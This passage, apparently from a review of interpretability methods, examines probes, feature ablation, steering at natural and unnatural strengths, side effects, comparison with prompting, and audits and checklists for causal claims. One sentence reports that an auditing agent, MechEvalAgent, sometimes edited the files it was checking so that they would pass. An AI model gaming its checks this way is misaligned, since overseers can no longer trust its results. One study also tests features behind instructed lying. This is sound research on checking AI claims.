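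Some of the study's matching feature counts follow from how the researchers set the threshold. They chose it so that the top 2% of the dictionary's 16,384 features, or 328, would pass. When they reset it in the same way for Gemma-2-9B, they again got 328, as they did in each of eight layers of the smaller model. These matches are built in, as the paper acknowledges, so they can't show that a larger model has the same number of causally active features.

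The growth figure also depends on the threshold. The researchers had said in advance that growth should stay below tenfold for at least four of five thresholds, but it did so for three. With the threshold at three-tenths of its usual value, growth was 12.3-fold. At one-tenth it was 21.4-fold, more than the number of firing features grew. The researchers also report in an appendix that growth was 4.0- to 4.7-fold for thresholds from a quarter to four times the usual one. That range includes three-tenths, so the appendix result is hard to reconcile with the 12.3-fold figure.

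The choice of dictionaries matters even more. The main result uses dictionaries with about the same number of features active on each token. In the standard dictionaries, that number varies with width, and the causally active count reached 28,801, about 88 times the starting figure. Holding the number of features active per token constant makes the comparison fairer, but 4.35 is clearly not a fixed property of the model.

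A feature can be essential for one task and still look unimportant on average. Marks and colleagues had annotated 56 features in one layer of Pythia-70M. On prompts about subject–verb agreement, the 5% of features with the highest attribution included 55 of these, but on general text, attribution recovered only 4% of them.

### What a probe can read and what the model uses

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, studied a task where it is clear what a model might compute along the way. They trained small transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B, with D giving the digit's position. The answer is

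⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For N = 100, B = 7 and D = 2, the quotient N/B^D is 100/49, or about 2.04, so the answer is 2.

A probe could read the quotient from the activations at the token for D with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. A linear prediction from N, B and D reached only 0.50. This might suggest that the model computes the quotient there and passes it on to the positions that produce the answer.

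To test this, Darade and Thorat patched only what the answer positions read from the D token, using values from a second prompt with a different answer. If this route carried the quotient, changing any one of N, B or D should affect the answer. The model gave the second prompt's answer 99.84% of the time when the prompts differed only in D, and never when they differed only in N or only in B. The route carries the digit position, and the answer positions receive N and B mostly by other routes.

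The researchers could also read the quotient fairly well from networks with untrained weights, so some of the probe's success doesn't depend on what the model learned. They limit their conclusion to this route because the model may still calculate the quotient at the answer positions.

Even when an intervention changes the output, a probe-like readout may be a poor guide to the size of the change. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B passages in various languages and a table that assigned a symbol to each language, then asked for the symbol for the passage's language. Mazaheri tracked the language with a lens, a linear readout that estimates which words the model is ready to report.

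At layer 39, Mazaheri patched in activations from a passage in another language, using the whole residual stream, the attention output or a single attention head. The three patches moved the lens towards the other language by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the answer differed 7.4-fold. The residual stream patch moved the margin between the other language's symbol and the remaining wrong ones by 2.56, while the other two moved it by 0.44 and 0.35. The model chose the other language's symbol in 29 of 80 cases with the residual stream patch, once with the attention output and never with the single head.

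### Removing the features behind a truth probe

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) asked whether the features a probe relies on are the ones that drive the model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, and used a probe that detects whether the statement is true. They then ranked the SAE features at one layer twice, once by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's and once by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False".

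The rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. That overlap is far more than chance would produce, but only 11% to 14% of each list. The researchers then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the answer flipped.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Learned selection that also considers activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
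| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest match to the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features closest to the probe changed the probe's reading three times as much as removing those high on both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. The size of the disturbance doesn't explain why fewer answers flipped, because removing the features closest to the probe took away more of the activation (13.9% of its length, compared with 5.7%).

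This is partly because matching directions ignores how active a feature is. A feature's contribution to the probe is its activation multiplied by its match with the probe. A feature with a match of 0.9 that never fires contributes nothing, while one with a match of 0.3 and an activation of 5 contributes 1.5. The learned selection took both match and activation into account and flipped the most answers.

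The results are less damaging to probes than the title suggests. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so that direction does affect the model's behaviour. The features with the highest gradients did no better than those closest to the probe, so the small overlap between the rankings is weak evidence that the probe's features are unimportant. The random control is easy to beat, because most SAE features are inactive on any given prompt and removing 16 at random removes almost nothing. The study also covers only one layer of one model.

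When the researchers removed the features high on both rankings, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the flips did not make the model more honest. Removing the features mainly made the model say "False" more often, but someone who saw only the flip rate might have described them as features that make the model lie.

### Statistical and practical importance

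An ablation with a statistically significant effect on the logits may make no practical difference. Suppose removing a feature lowers a logit difference of 3.0 by 0.02 on average, and the change varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.4. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.4/√10,000, or 0.004, so the effect is five standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce an effect that large less than once in a million tries. But if the model is choosing between two answers, the probability of the right one falls only from 95.26% to 95.17%, which is about one extra mistake in 1,100 prompts.

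However, the same average could hide an important feature. If the feature lowers the logit difference by 2.0 on one prompt in 100 and has no effect on the rest, the average is still 0.02. On the affected prompts, the probability of the right answer falls from 95% to 73%. Researchers should therefore report the effect on prompts where the feature is active as well as the overall average.

Reporting both logits and behaviour is also useful. Mazaheri's attention patch measurably shifted the answer's margin but changed the chosen symbol in only one of 80 cases. Counting only changed answers would have made the patch seem to have almost no effect, while the logits alone would have made it seem more consequential than it was. A claim about what a model does requires a final measurement of that behaviour, such as the change in a classifier's decisions after SHIFT's ablations.

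### Steering beyond the natural range

Steering shows that a feature can change behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it, because steering often makes the feature far more active than any ordinary prompt would. *Case Study* notes that demonstrations commonly set features to five to ten times their typical activation. A change that large may change the output through parts of the network that normal variation in the feature never affects.

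*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tests a published feature of Gemma 2 2B that fires on the names of people and things the model doesn't know. Steering with the feature raised the share of questions about unknown names that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. This increase alone doesn't establish that the model uses the feature to decide whether to decline when it isn't being steered.

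When Che and Li set the feature to a value near the top of its natural range, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to the much higher value reached by steering raised the share by 12 points. Both tests changed only the last token of the name, while the original steering, which raised the share by 46 points, changed every token from the name to the end of the prompt. The unnaturally high value therefore explains only part of the difference between 46 points and 1.5.

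They also checked that their method could detect an effect at natural strengths. They set a different direction, one for refusing instructions, to its average value on refused prompts, and this raised refusals by 29 points.

In a similar test, a feature for familiar names carried little or none of the information that made a model more accurate when questions used common names. For example, the model answered questions about a video game more accurately when they used its common name, "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole residual stream from the common name's last token into the other prompt recovered 10.6 points of this, which shows that the information was at that token. Copying only the feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points.

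Che and Li propose measuring how much of a natural difference a feature can account for. Suppose a model declines 60% of questions about unknown names and 20% of those about known names, a gap of 40 points. The researcher can test the feature in three ways:

- **Installation.** Copy the feature's value from an unknown-name prompt into a matched known-name prompt. If the model now declines 50%, installation accounts for 30 of the 40 points, or 0.75.
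- **Removal.** Copy the known-name value into the unknown-name prompt. If the model still declines 50%, removal accounts for 10 of the 40 points, or 0.25.
- **Rescue.** Make an earlier change that disrupts the behaviour, then restore the feature to its original value and measure how much of the behaviour returns.

Installation tests whether the feature is sufficient for the behaviour, while removal and rescue test whether the model uses it. The table shows results for the unknown-name feature, directions calculated from the average difference between known and unknown names, and a set of 147 agreement features from Marks and colleagues.

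| Feature or direction | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |
| Average difference, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Average difference, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

The agreement features do well on every test. The unknown-name feature accounts for little of the natural difference, and neither of its scores is clearly above zero.

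Llama's direction is nearly sufficient to make the model decline, but removing it has little effect. The OR network from the section on rival circuits behaves this way, because switching on one unit produces the output and switching off one of two active units changes nothing. A network that needs both units behaves in the opposite way, which is closer to the pattern for Gemma's direction. Redundancy probably isn't the whole explanation for Llama, though, because restoring a true alternative route should have brought back most of the behaviour, and restoring the direction brought back only 26%.

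These tests are much better than steering at a single high strength, but they don't guarantee that the model is in a natural state, because setting one feature to a natural value can still produce a combination of activations that no prompt would. The result also depends on how researchers write the value into the model. For the agreement features, a method that matched the requested values more precisely lowered installation from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56, because it changed other parts of the residual stream.

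### When ablation changes nothing

A feature can contribute to a behaviour even if ablating it has no effect. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chatbot's personas, gives two reasons. A dictionary may split one concept among several features, so ablating one leaves the others in place. The model may also have the same information at several tokens, so it can recover the information from one token after the researcher removes it from another.

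The measured effect of a feature can depend heavily on how widely it is ablated. Setting Che and Li's refusal direction to zero at one layer and token lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it from every layer and token lowered them by 45. A researcher who tried only the narrower ablation would have concluded that the direction had little influence on refusals.

*Many Are My Names* uses steering instead, because adding a feature's direction can produce an effect even if other features carry the same information. Steering is a good way to find out what a direction can do, and it may suggest which behaviours to investigate, but it can't show that the model uses the feature. According to the paper, steering puts the model in an unusual state, and the strength was chosen partly to make the resulting text easy to judge.

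A better response to a null result is to ablate related features together, at all the tokens where they appear, and compare the damage with that from ablating an equally large group of active but unrelated features. If the group matters but its members don't individually, the researcher can claim that the group is important.

Null results also differ in how much they rule out. Che and Li's interval of −1.2 to 4.2 points makes a large effect at that token unlikely. An average change of zero on 20 prompts might be compatible with an effect of 20 points in either direction, so it is little evidence of whether the feature matters.

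### Dose and controls

If a feature contributes to a behaviour, changing it more should usually change the behaviour more, at least within its natural range. The effect of steering at a given strength varies widely between features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature for the health effects of coffee that steered text as expected at a strength of 5, produced unexpected results at 6 and broke the model's output at 8. Other features had no visible effect below 10. An accurate demonstration at a strength of 5 could therefore still mislead readers about what the feature does.

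Steering every feature at the same strength doesn't make the comparison fair. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that features need different amounts of steering to have the same effect on behaviour, and that crowding by features with similar directions partly predicts the amount. A feature that seems to have no effect at a standard strength may need more steering. Testing several strengths and reporting the whole curve, with the naturally occurring strengths marked, is more informative. A sudden jump in that curve isn't necessarily a problem, since a gradual change in the logits can abruptly change the chosen answer.

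Researchers also need a matched control, such as a random direction of equal size. Mazaheri used this control to test the direction that the lens associates with the substituted language. When the patch included that direction, the model often gave the other language's symbol. Removing the direction from the patch made this response less frequent by 11 to 19 percentage points, depending on how Mazaheri paired the passages. Removing a random direction, scaled to take away exactly as much, changed the frequency by at most 1.3 points.

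Mazaheri then used a harder control, removing the directions for other languages. The average effect was at most 1.7 points, and the largest for any language was 4.2. This control is harder because the language directions resemble one another, while a random direction probably wouldn't resemble any of them. The random control shows that the effect isn't just general disruption, and this one shows that it is specific to the right language's direction. At least half of the patch's effect remained after that direction was removed, so other parts of the activation matter too.

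### Damage to other abilities

A feature may pass these tests and still affect much more than the behaviour in its label. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three language models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects, so researchers can't rule out a side effect just because two directions are dissimilar.

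Steering can also make a model less capable in general as a side effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method of steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 16 points. The same method did little harm when steering towards compassion. Steering towards honesty did more harm because the method treated neutral text as not honest enough and altered it too.

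*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) set a limit on how much ability the model could lose, then chose how strongly to steer. It used directions based on the difference between examples that show a behaviour and examples that don't. With a limit of 1%, 37.5% of the interventions that changed behaviour passed both the behavioural and the capability tests. With a limit of 3%, 72.7% did, and raising it to 5% helped little. The effects on behaviour generalised well to held-out data, with a correlation of 0.945, but unevenly to text the model wrote freely. Some interventions that stayed within the limit still damaged abilities that the chosen tests didn't cover.

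How to interpret an ablation's side effects depends on the claim. If ablating a "deception" feature also ruins the model's arithmetic, the feature is clearly important, but the evidence no longer supports calling it a deception feature. It may carry something that both tasks need, or the ablation may have disrupted the model in general. Closely related tasks are especially useful for testing whether a feature is specific to deception. For example, ablating it should affect deception more than fiction or sarcasm, which also contain statements that aren't literally true.

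### Comparing steering with a prompt

A feature meant to control a model should be compared with simpler ways of controlling it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 500 concepts on two sizes of Gemma 2. Another language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. For example, scores of 2, 2 and 0.5 have an ordinary average of 1.5 but a harmonic mean of 1.

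| Method | Average steering score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength on one set of instructions and tested it on another, so a poor choice of strength is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Stronger steering always made the model worse at following instructions.

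The study also shows that a feature's activations are a poor guide to how well it steers the model. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the SAE feature that best detected each concept, the average detection score (AUROC) rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour aren't the best ones for producing it.

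SAEs may have performed poorly partly because of how researchers choose and label features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that SAEs come close to LoRA on the same benchmark when researchers use labelled data for both steps. This is a large improvement, but SAEs would still be well behind prompting even if they matched LoRA's original score. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), a newer and broader comparison, found that no current method of steering activations offered a better trade-off between the intended effect and side effects than prompting did, on either model tested.

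These comparisons are strong evidence against claims that steering with SAE features is the best way to control a model, but weaker evidence about whether the model uses the features. A prompt that asks for text about the Golden Gate Bridge may work partly by activating a bridge feature, along with many others that help the model write sensibly about the bridge. To test this, a researcher could give the model the prompt, hold the bridge feature at its value from a neutral prompt, and see whether the model still writes about the bridge.

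## Audits of published claims and proposals for pass/fail rules

The tests above help only if researchers run them, report them accurately and claim no more than the results support. Two audits from 2026 checked whether interpretability researchers do this, and several other papers propose rules or test them in practice.

### Pearl's ladder

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), sorts claims and evidence with a classification from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His "ladder" has three levels:

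- **Association.** Do two things occur together? For example, some activations may differ between the prompts that a model refuses and those that it answers.
- **Intervention.** Does changing one thing change the other? Researchers might set those activations to new values and find that the model refuses more often.
- **Counterfactual.** Would a change have altered the result in one particular case? If a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training) has already worked, researchers might ask what change in the activations would have made the model refuse it.

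Evidence from one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher level. Activations that predict refusal may have no effect on it, because an earlier part of the model may cause both. Intervening on the activations can show that they do affect refusal, but not that they are the only mechanism behind it or that the effect will extend to new jailbreaks.

Joshi and colleagues compare what researchers want to claim with what their methods usually show.

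| Method | What researchers want to claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Its features are the model's one true set of concepts | Its features rebuild the activations sparsely |
| Automatic labels | The feature stands for the concept in its label | The label predicts when the feature fires on new text |
| Circuit discovery | The circuit is a key cause of the behaviour | Ablating the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts |

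They classify the first two kinds of evidence as association, the third as intervention, and all three claims as counterfactual. They also say that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for some claims about networks, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed and see what happens, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point.

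Counterfactuals about concepts are much harder to test. To find out whether a model would have refused a request if it had recognised it as harmful, a researcher needs to change only that recognition. The available data may not be enough to identify such a change. For instance, if sentiment and topic always change together in the examples, no analysis of those examples can separate them.

### An audit of stated assumptions

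Even an intervention supports a causal claim only under certain conditions, which econometricians call identification assumptions. Suppose patching a direction changes a model's answer. To conclude that the model normally uses that direction, the researcher must assume that the patch didn't work through a dormant pathway, like the one in Makelov and colleagues' example.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state the identification assumptions behind their causal claims. They first examined ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, all coded by one person. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as enough support for a causal claim, and three more did so with caveats.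 The other two, both mainly about weaknesses in existing methods, kept the score and the assumptions separate.

For a larger audit, two people independently coded 30 papers, seeing only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and research area. Again, neither found a section on identification assumptions. A section in the main text wouldn't appear in an abstract, so they were almost certain to find none, and the result is weak evidence about what the papers contain.

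The coders also disagreed about much of what they did see. They agreed on what kind of claim the abstract made for 80% of papers, but on whether it disclosed assumptions for only 57%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.26 for disclosure. Either 19 or 26 papers counted as putting a validation score in place of an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

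Some of the coding in the smaller audit is also open to challenge. Lin and Liu coded Wang and colleagues' study of indirect objects as having no test that could have counted against its claim. But the study directly tested whether the circuit was complete by searching for worst-case subsets of heads, and the circuit failed that test.

The audits are therefore good evidence that several prominent papers don't list their assumptions in one place, but much weaker evidence that researchers ignore those assumptions. Lin and Liu say neither sample was meant to estimate how common the problem is across the field.

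### Running the code again

You can't tell from reading a paper whether its code produces the reported results. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that reads a study, runs its code and fills in a checklist. The checklist covers whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether they hold for new data or models.

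They tried it on 30 pieces of interpretability research. AI agents produced 20 of these, half replicating known results and half answering open questions. The other ten were code repositories by human researchers. Three of the paper's authors also checked the work by hand with the same checklist, with one person per project taking 2.2 hours on average.

The human reviewers found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of them and reported another 51 that the reviewers had not reported. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, most often a missing test of statistical significance.

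Some of the failures undermined the main claim. One AI-written study of indirect objects concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another claimed a circuit was important even though removing it did less damage than removing random parts (0.73 times as much). Other failures, such as repeated blocks of code, mattered less.

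Some of the 51 additional reports may be false alarms. The agent checked each project three times, and an item failed if it failed on any run, which catches more errors but also flags more items wrongly. Reviewers rated the agent's judgements above 4.7 out of 5, but they had co-written the paper and rated only one of the three runs. AI agents wrote two-thirds of the projects, so the failure rates are also weak evidence about published research.

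The audit gives better evidence that running the code helps. When Bai and colleagues stopped the agent from running it, the agent's agreement with the human reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45%. Human checks still mattered, because the reviewers found 20 failures that the agent missed. In one, a study had presented a figure from a single translation task as an average over all its tasks. In early trials the agent sometimes edited the files it was checking to make them pass, so the researchers had to restrict its access.

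### Disclosure and checklists

Lin and Liu propose that a paper making a causal claim should:

1. say in the abstract that the claim is causal;
2. name the strategy that is supposed to establish the cause, such as activation patching;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each;
4. give a test of each core assumption, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a result that would count against it;
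5. explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

For the indirect-object circuit, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every route to the answer, that patching does not activate dormant routes, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Wang and colleagues' own tests contradict the first assumption, so the fifth step would require them to claim to have found only part of the mechanism.

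Disclosing an assumption doesn't make it true, and researchers could paste the same list of assumptions into every paper. Lin and Liu accept that risk and want reviewers to look for real tests. Even an untested list has some value, because other researchers can use it to see which experiment could overturn the claim.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want researchers to develop shared guidelines and revise them continuously. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare.

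Their example of a checklist is for claims that a circuit is minimal. It asks whether the explanation:

- claims a minimal or sparse circuit, and identifies one that is actually small;
- gives evidence that the circuit is sufficient and that it is necessary;
- holds on new or shifted data and doesn't rest on hand-picked cases;
- includes interventions and comparisons with null baselines;
- holds across several random seeds;
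- considers what happens when the search has to choose between equally ranked parts.

A language model applied the checklist to a toy description of an indirect-object circuit, and the description passed every item except the last two. This kind of check can find missing experiments quickly, but the language model only judged whether the description gave evidence for each item. It didn't rerun any experiments or measure how strong the evidence was, so a description could pass the necessity item by reporting one badly controlled ablation. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

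### A criterion that failed

Numerical criteria are harder to satisfy with good writing alone, especially if researchers set them in advance. Researchers should also decide in advance what happens if a criterion is not met. *Causal Structure is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled* covers this in unusual detail.

Its author, Xun, trained small language models that contained a library of slots for causal knowledge, to test whether labelling the types of evidence during training made particular slots specialise in particular types. Each model's score was the number of standard deviations by which the match between slots and types exceeded the match after shuffling the labels. One criterion required control models trained without labels to score between −2 and 2, because otherwise the specialisation might come from something other than the labels.

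In the larger version, with 125 million parameters, one control scored 2.38. Xun suspended the claim and looked for the cause. An untrained model scored −0.23 and shuffled labels gave scores from −1.72 to 1.36, so the analysis wasn't creating the effect. A second control of the same design, trained from a new random seed, scored 3.89, so the design itself evidently produced some specialisation.

Xun therefore changed the question to whether specialisation was stronger with labels than without. The new criterion required all six differences between three labelled models and two controls to be at least 3 standard deviations. Five passed, but the sixth was 2.68. Xun kept the threshold and all six comparisons, and recorded a second failure.

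The rules then allowed one larger replication, with newly trained models and 1,280 questions instead of 320. This time the six differences ranged from 5.02 to 7.87, and the other required conditions were also met.

Changing the question after a failure is risky, because researchers can keep changing it until something passes. The final test used new data and a threshold that Xun had already fixed, which removes most of that concern. However, Xun kept the archive of rules, which gives outsiders less assurance than a public registry would. Xun also reports another control, which the criterion excluded. One of its three differences was only 2.21, so including it would have caused a third failure.

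Passing the criterion supported only the claim about specialisation. When Xun edited the slots in 150 cases, the model's answers barely changed. The structure was real, but the model didn't use it to produce its answers.

### Required conditions and averaged scores

When a claim has to meet several conditions, researchers can either average the scores or require a pass on each. Suppose a feature scores 0.95 for the size of its effect, 0.95 for having that effect on new prompts, 0.90 for being labelled with the right concept and 0.10 for having more effect than a matched control. The average is 0.725, which passes a threshold of 0.7. But the last score suggests that almost any change of the same size would have the same effect, so the three high scores don't support the claim.

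*A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* combines the two approaches. It converts each measurement x into a support score,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(x − τ)/s)),

where τ is the boundary between weak and strong support, s sets how quickly the score changes near it, and d is 1 if higher measurements are better and −1 if lower ones are. With a boundary of 0.2 and s = 0.1, an effect of 0.4 scores 0.88. The protocol then averages related scores, so one slightly weak measurement doesn't decide the result.

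Besides a high average, a causal verdict requires that the altered activations resemble naturally occurring ones and that the effect appear on the examples where the hypothesis predicts it. The protocol returns "Undetermined" if these checks fail or conflict, if 80% or less of the evidence is available, or if the leading verdict is ahead by 0.10 or less.

The researchers compared these rules with simpler ones on 41 cases where they knew whether the model used the information. The model used it in 7 of them.

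| Rule for concluding that the model uses the information | False causal verdicts out of 34 |
|---|---|
| It is readable from the activations | 13 |
| Interventions have an effect, with no validity checks | 7 |
| The full protocol | 1 |

The full protocol also recognised all seven real cases, so its extra conditions didn't make it miss any true claims here. It gave no verdict in 6 of the 41 cases. The sample is small, so even a rule that was wrong 10% of the time would have about a 13% chance of making at most one mistake in 34 cases.

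Adding conditions usually leads to more rejections of true claims. If a true claim has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent conditions, it has about a 60% chance of passing them all. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) shows that strict rules can quickly shrink a list of positive results. It applied increasingly strict rules to nine sets of results from attempts to correct tool-using language models by changing their internal activations.

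| Rule | Results accepted |
|---|---|
| Performance improved overall | 9 |
| The effect was also specific to the intervention | 6 |
| The changed outputs were also correct | 5 |
| Side effects also stayed within a limit | 4 |
| That limit was also strict enough to mean something | 3 |
| All ten conditions held, allowing for statistical uncertainty | 1 |

The researchers applied the rules retrospectively to results from different protocols. Without independent evidence of which interventions worked, we can't tell whether all eight claims rejected by the strictest rule were false.

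### How a wrong claim can pass

Even a strict numerical threshold can be arbitrary. In the smaller version of Xun's study, the average strength of specialisation was 0.0998, just below the 0.10 required to call it strong. Xun followed the study's rules and called the result moderate, but we learn nothing about the model from a difference of 0.0002. If researchers choose the threshold after seeing the result, they can set it just below their own score. Reporting the score with its uncertainty lets readers apply a different threshold.

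The measure may also be wrong for the claim. Lan and colleagues imagine a model that flags urgent medical cases, and researchers who score its parts only by the probability of the word "urgent". Suppose patching a part raises that probability from 10% to 15% and raises the probability of "routine" from 20% to 30%. The part seems to matter by their score, but "routine" is still twice as likely as "urgent", so the logit difference between the two words hasn't changed.

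An average can hide a complete failure on the cases that matter most. If a test has 950 ordinary prompts and 50 unusual ones, a circuit that predicts every ordinary answer and no unusual one scores 95%. Researchers can make this problem worse by choosing the prompts after seeing how the circuit performs on them. Even an innocent choice of examples can change the result. One study that Bai and colleagues checked reported a correlation of 0.66 without saying that it came from only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72. The smaller sample made the result look worse, but readers had no way of knowing that.

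A criterion is also useless if a wrong explanation would pass it. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four thresholds before analysing a small transformer that checks sequences of brackets. The first required the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the ideal algorithm's to be at most 0.0001. It was 0.000174, and McCann reported a miss.

The other three results were almost perfect, but someone could have swapped the labels on two attention heads and still passed all three tests. The weights in the explanation matched the model's exactly because the explanation was the trained model itself, with some weights merged and labels added to its parts. The predicted effects of interventions had correlations of more than 0.999 with the measured effects because McCann predicted them with a version of integrated gradients whose results must equal the measured effects, apart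 from small numerical errors.

McCann says these passes are no evidence that the explanation captures the mechanism. A more informative test used one model to predict the effects of ablations in four others with different starting weights. The correlations fell to between 0.52 and 0.69, below the required 0.99.

Researchers can look for this problem by testing a decoy, an explanation they know to be wrong. McCann made one by damaging the weights the model uses to output the brackets' nesting depth. The decoy's divergence was 977 times the real model's, so the first criterion could detect that kind of error. Testing a criterion for what each head does would require a different decoy, such as one with the heads' labels swapped.

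### The case for fewer rules

Some researchers doubt that strict pass/fail rules are the best way to make progress. In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for a pragmatic approach that judges interpretability by its usefulness on real tasks. Under this approach, as Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should improve their methods against measurable proxies for their goals and needn't aim to explain a model's behaviour from its internals.

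This is a serious challenge to rules about completeness and uniqueness. If a method reliably detects deceptive answers, a developer may not care whether the features behind it form a complete circuit. A researcher could also spend months ruling out rival circuits for a behaviour that nobody needs to understand. Testing the work on a real task would quickly show whether it was helping.

The pragmatic approach still needs many of the same precautions, including new test data, fair baselines and a measure of success that researchers can't adjust afterwards. AxBench ran a pragmatic test when it compared steering with a simple prompt. Lan and colleagues add that people who say a method works still have to define "works" and check that their benchmark resembles real use. The pragmatic and causal approaches differ most when conditions change. A detector may succeed on today's models by relying on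 a pattern that disappears in later ones, and knowing the cause would help researchers predict when it will fail. Joshi and colleagues therefore present causal analysis as a complement to the pragmatic approach.

Anthropic's interpretability team argued in 2024 that careful qualitative observation can be strong evidence when it reveals structure too rich to be an artefact of the method. Early microscopists, for example, didn't need a numerical threshold to see that plants contain cells. Requiring one too soon can lead researchers to study whatever is easy to measure, and a single number can hide patterns they would notice by looking at the examples.

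This is a good objection to requiring a score for every finding, and it fits Lan and colleagues' view that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. Causal claims still need interventions, because even very clear structure may play no part in a behaviour. For example, the specialised slots in Xun's models were much too well organised to be a coincidence, yet editing them had almost no effect on the answers.
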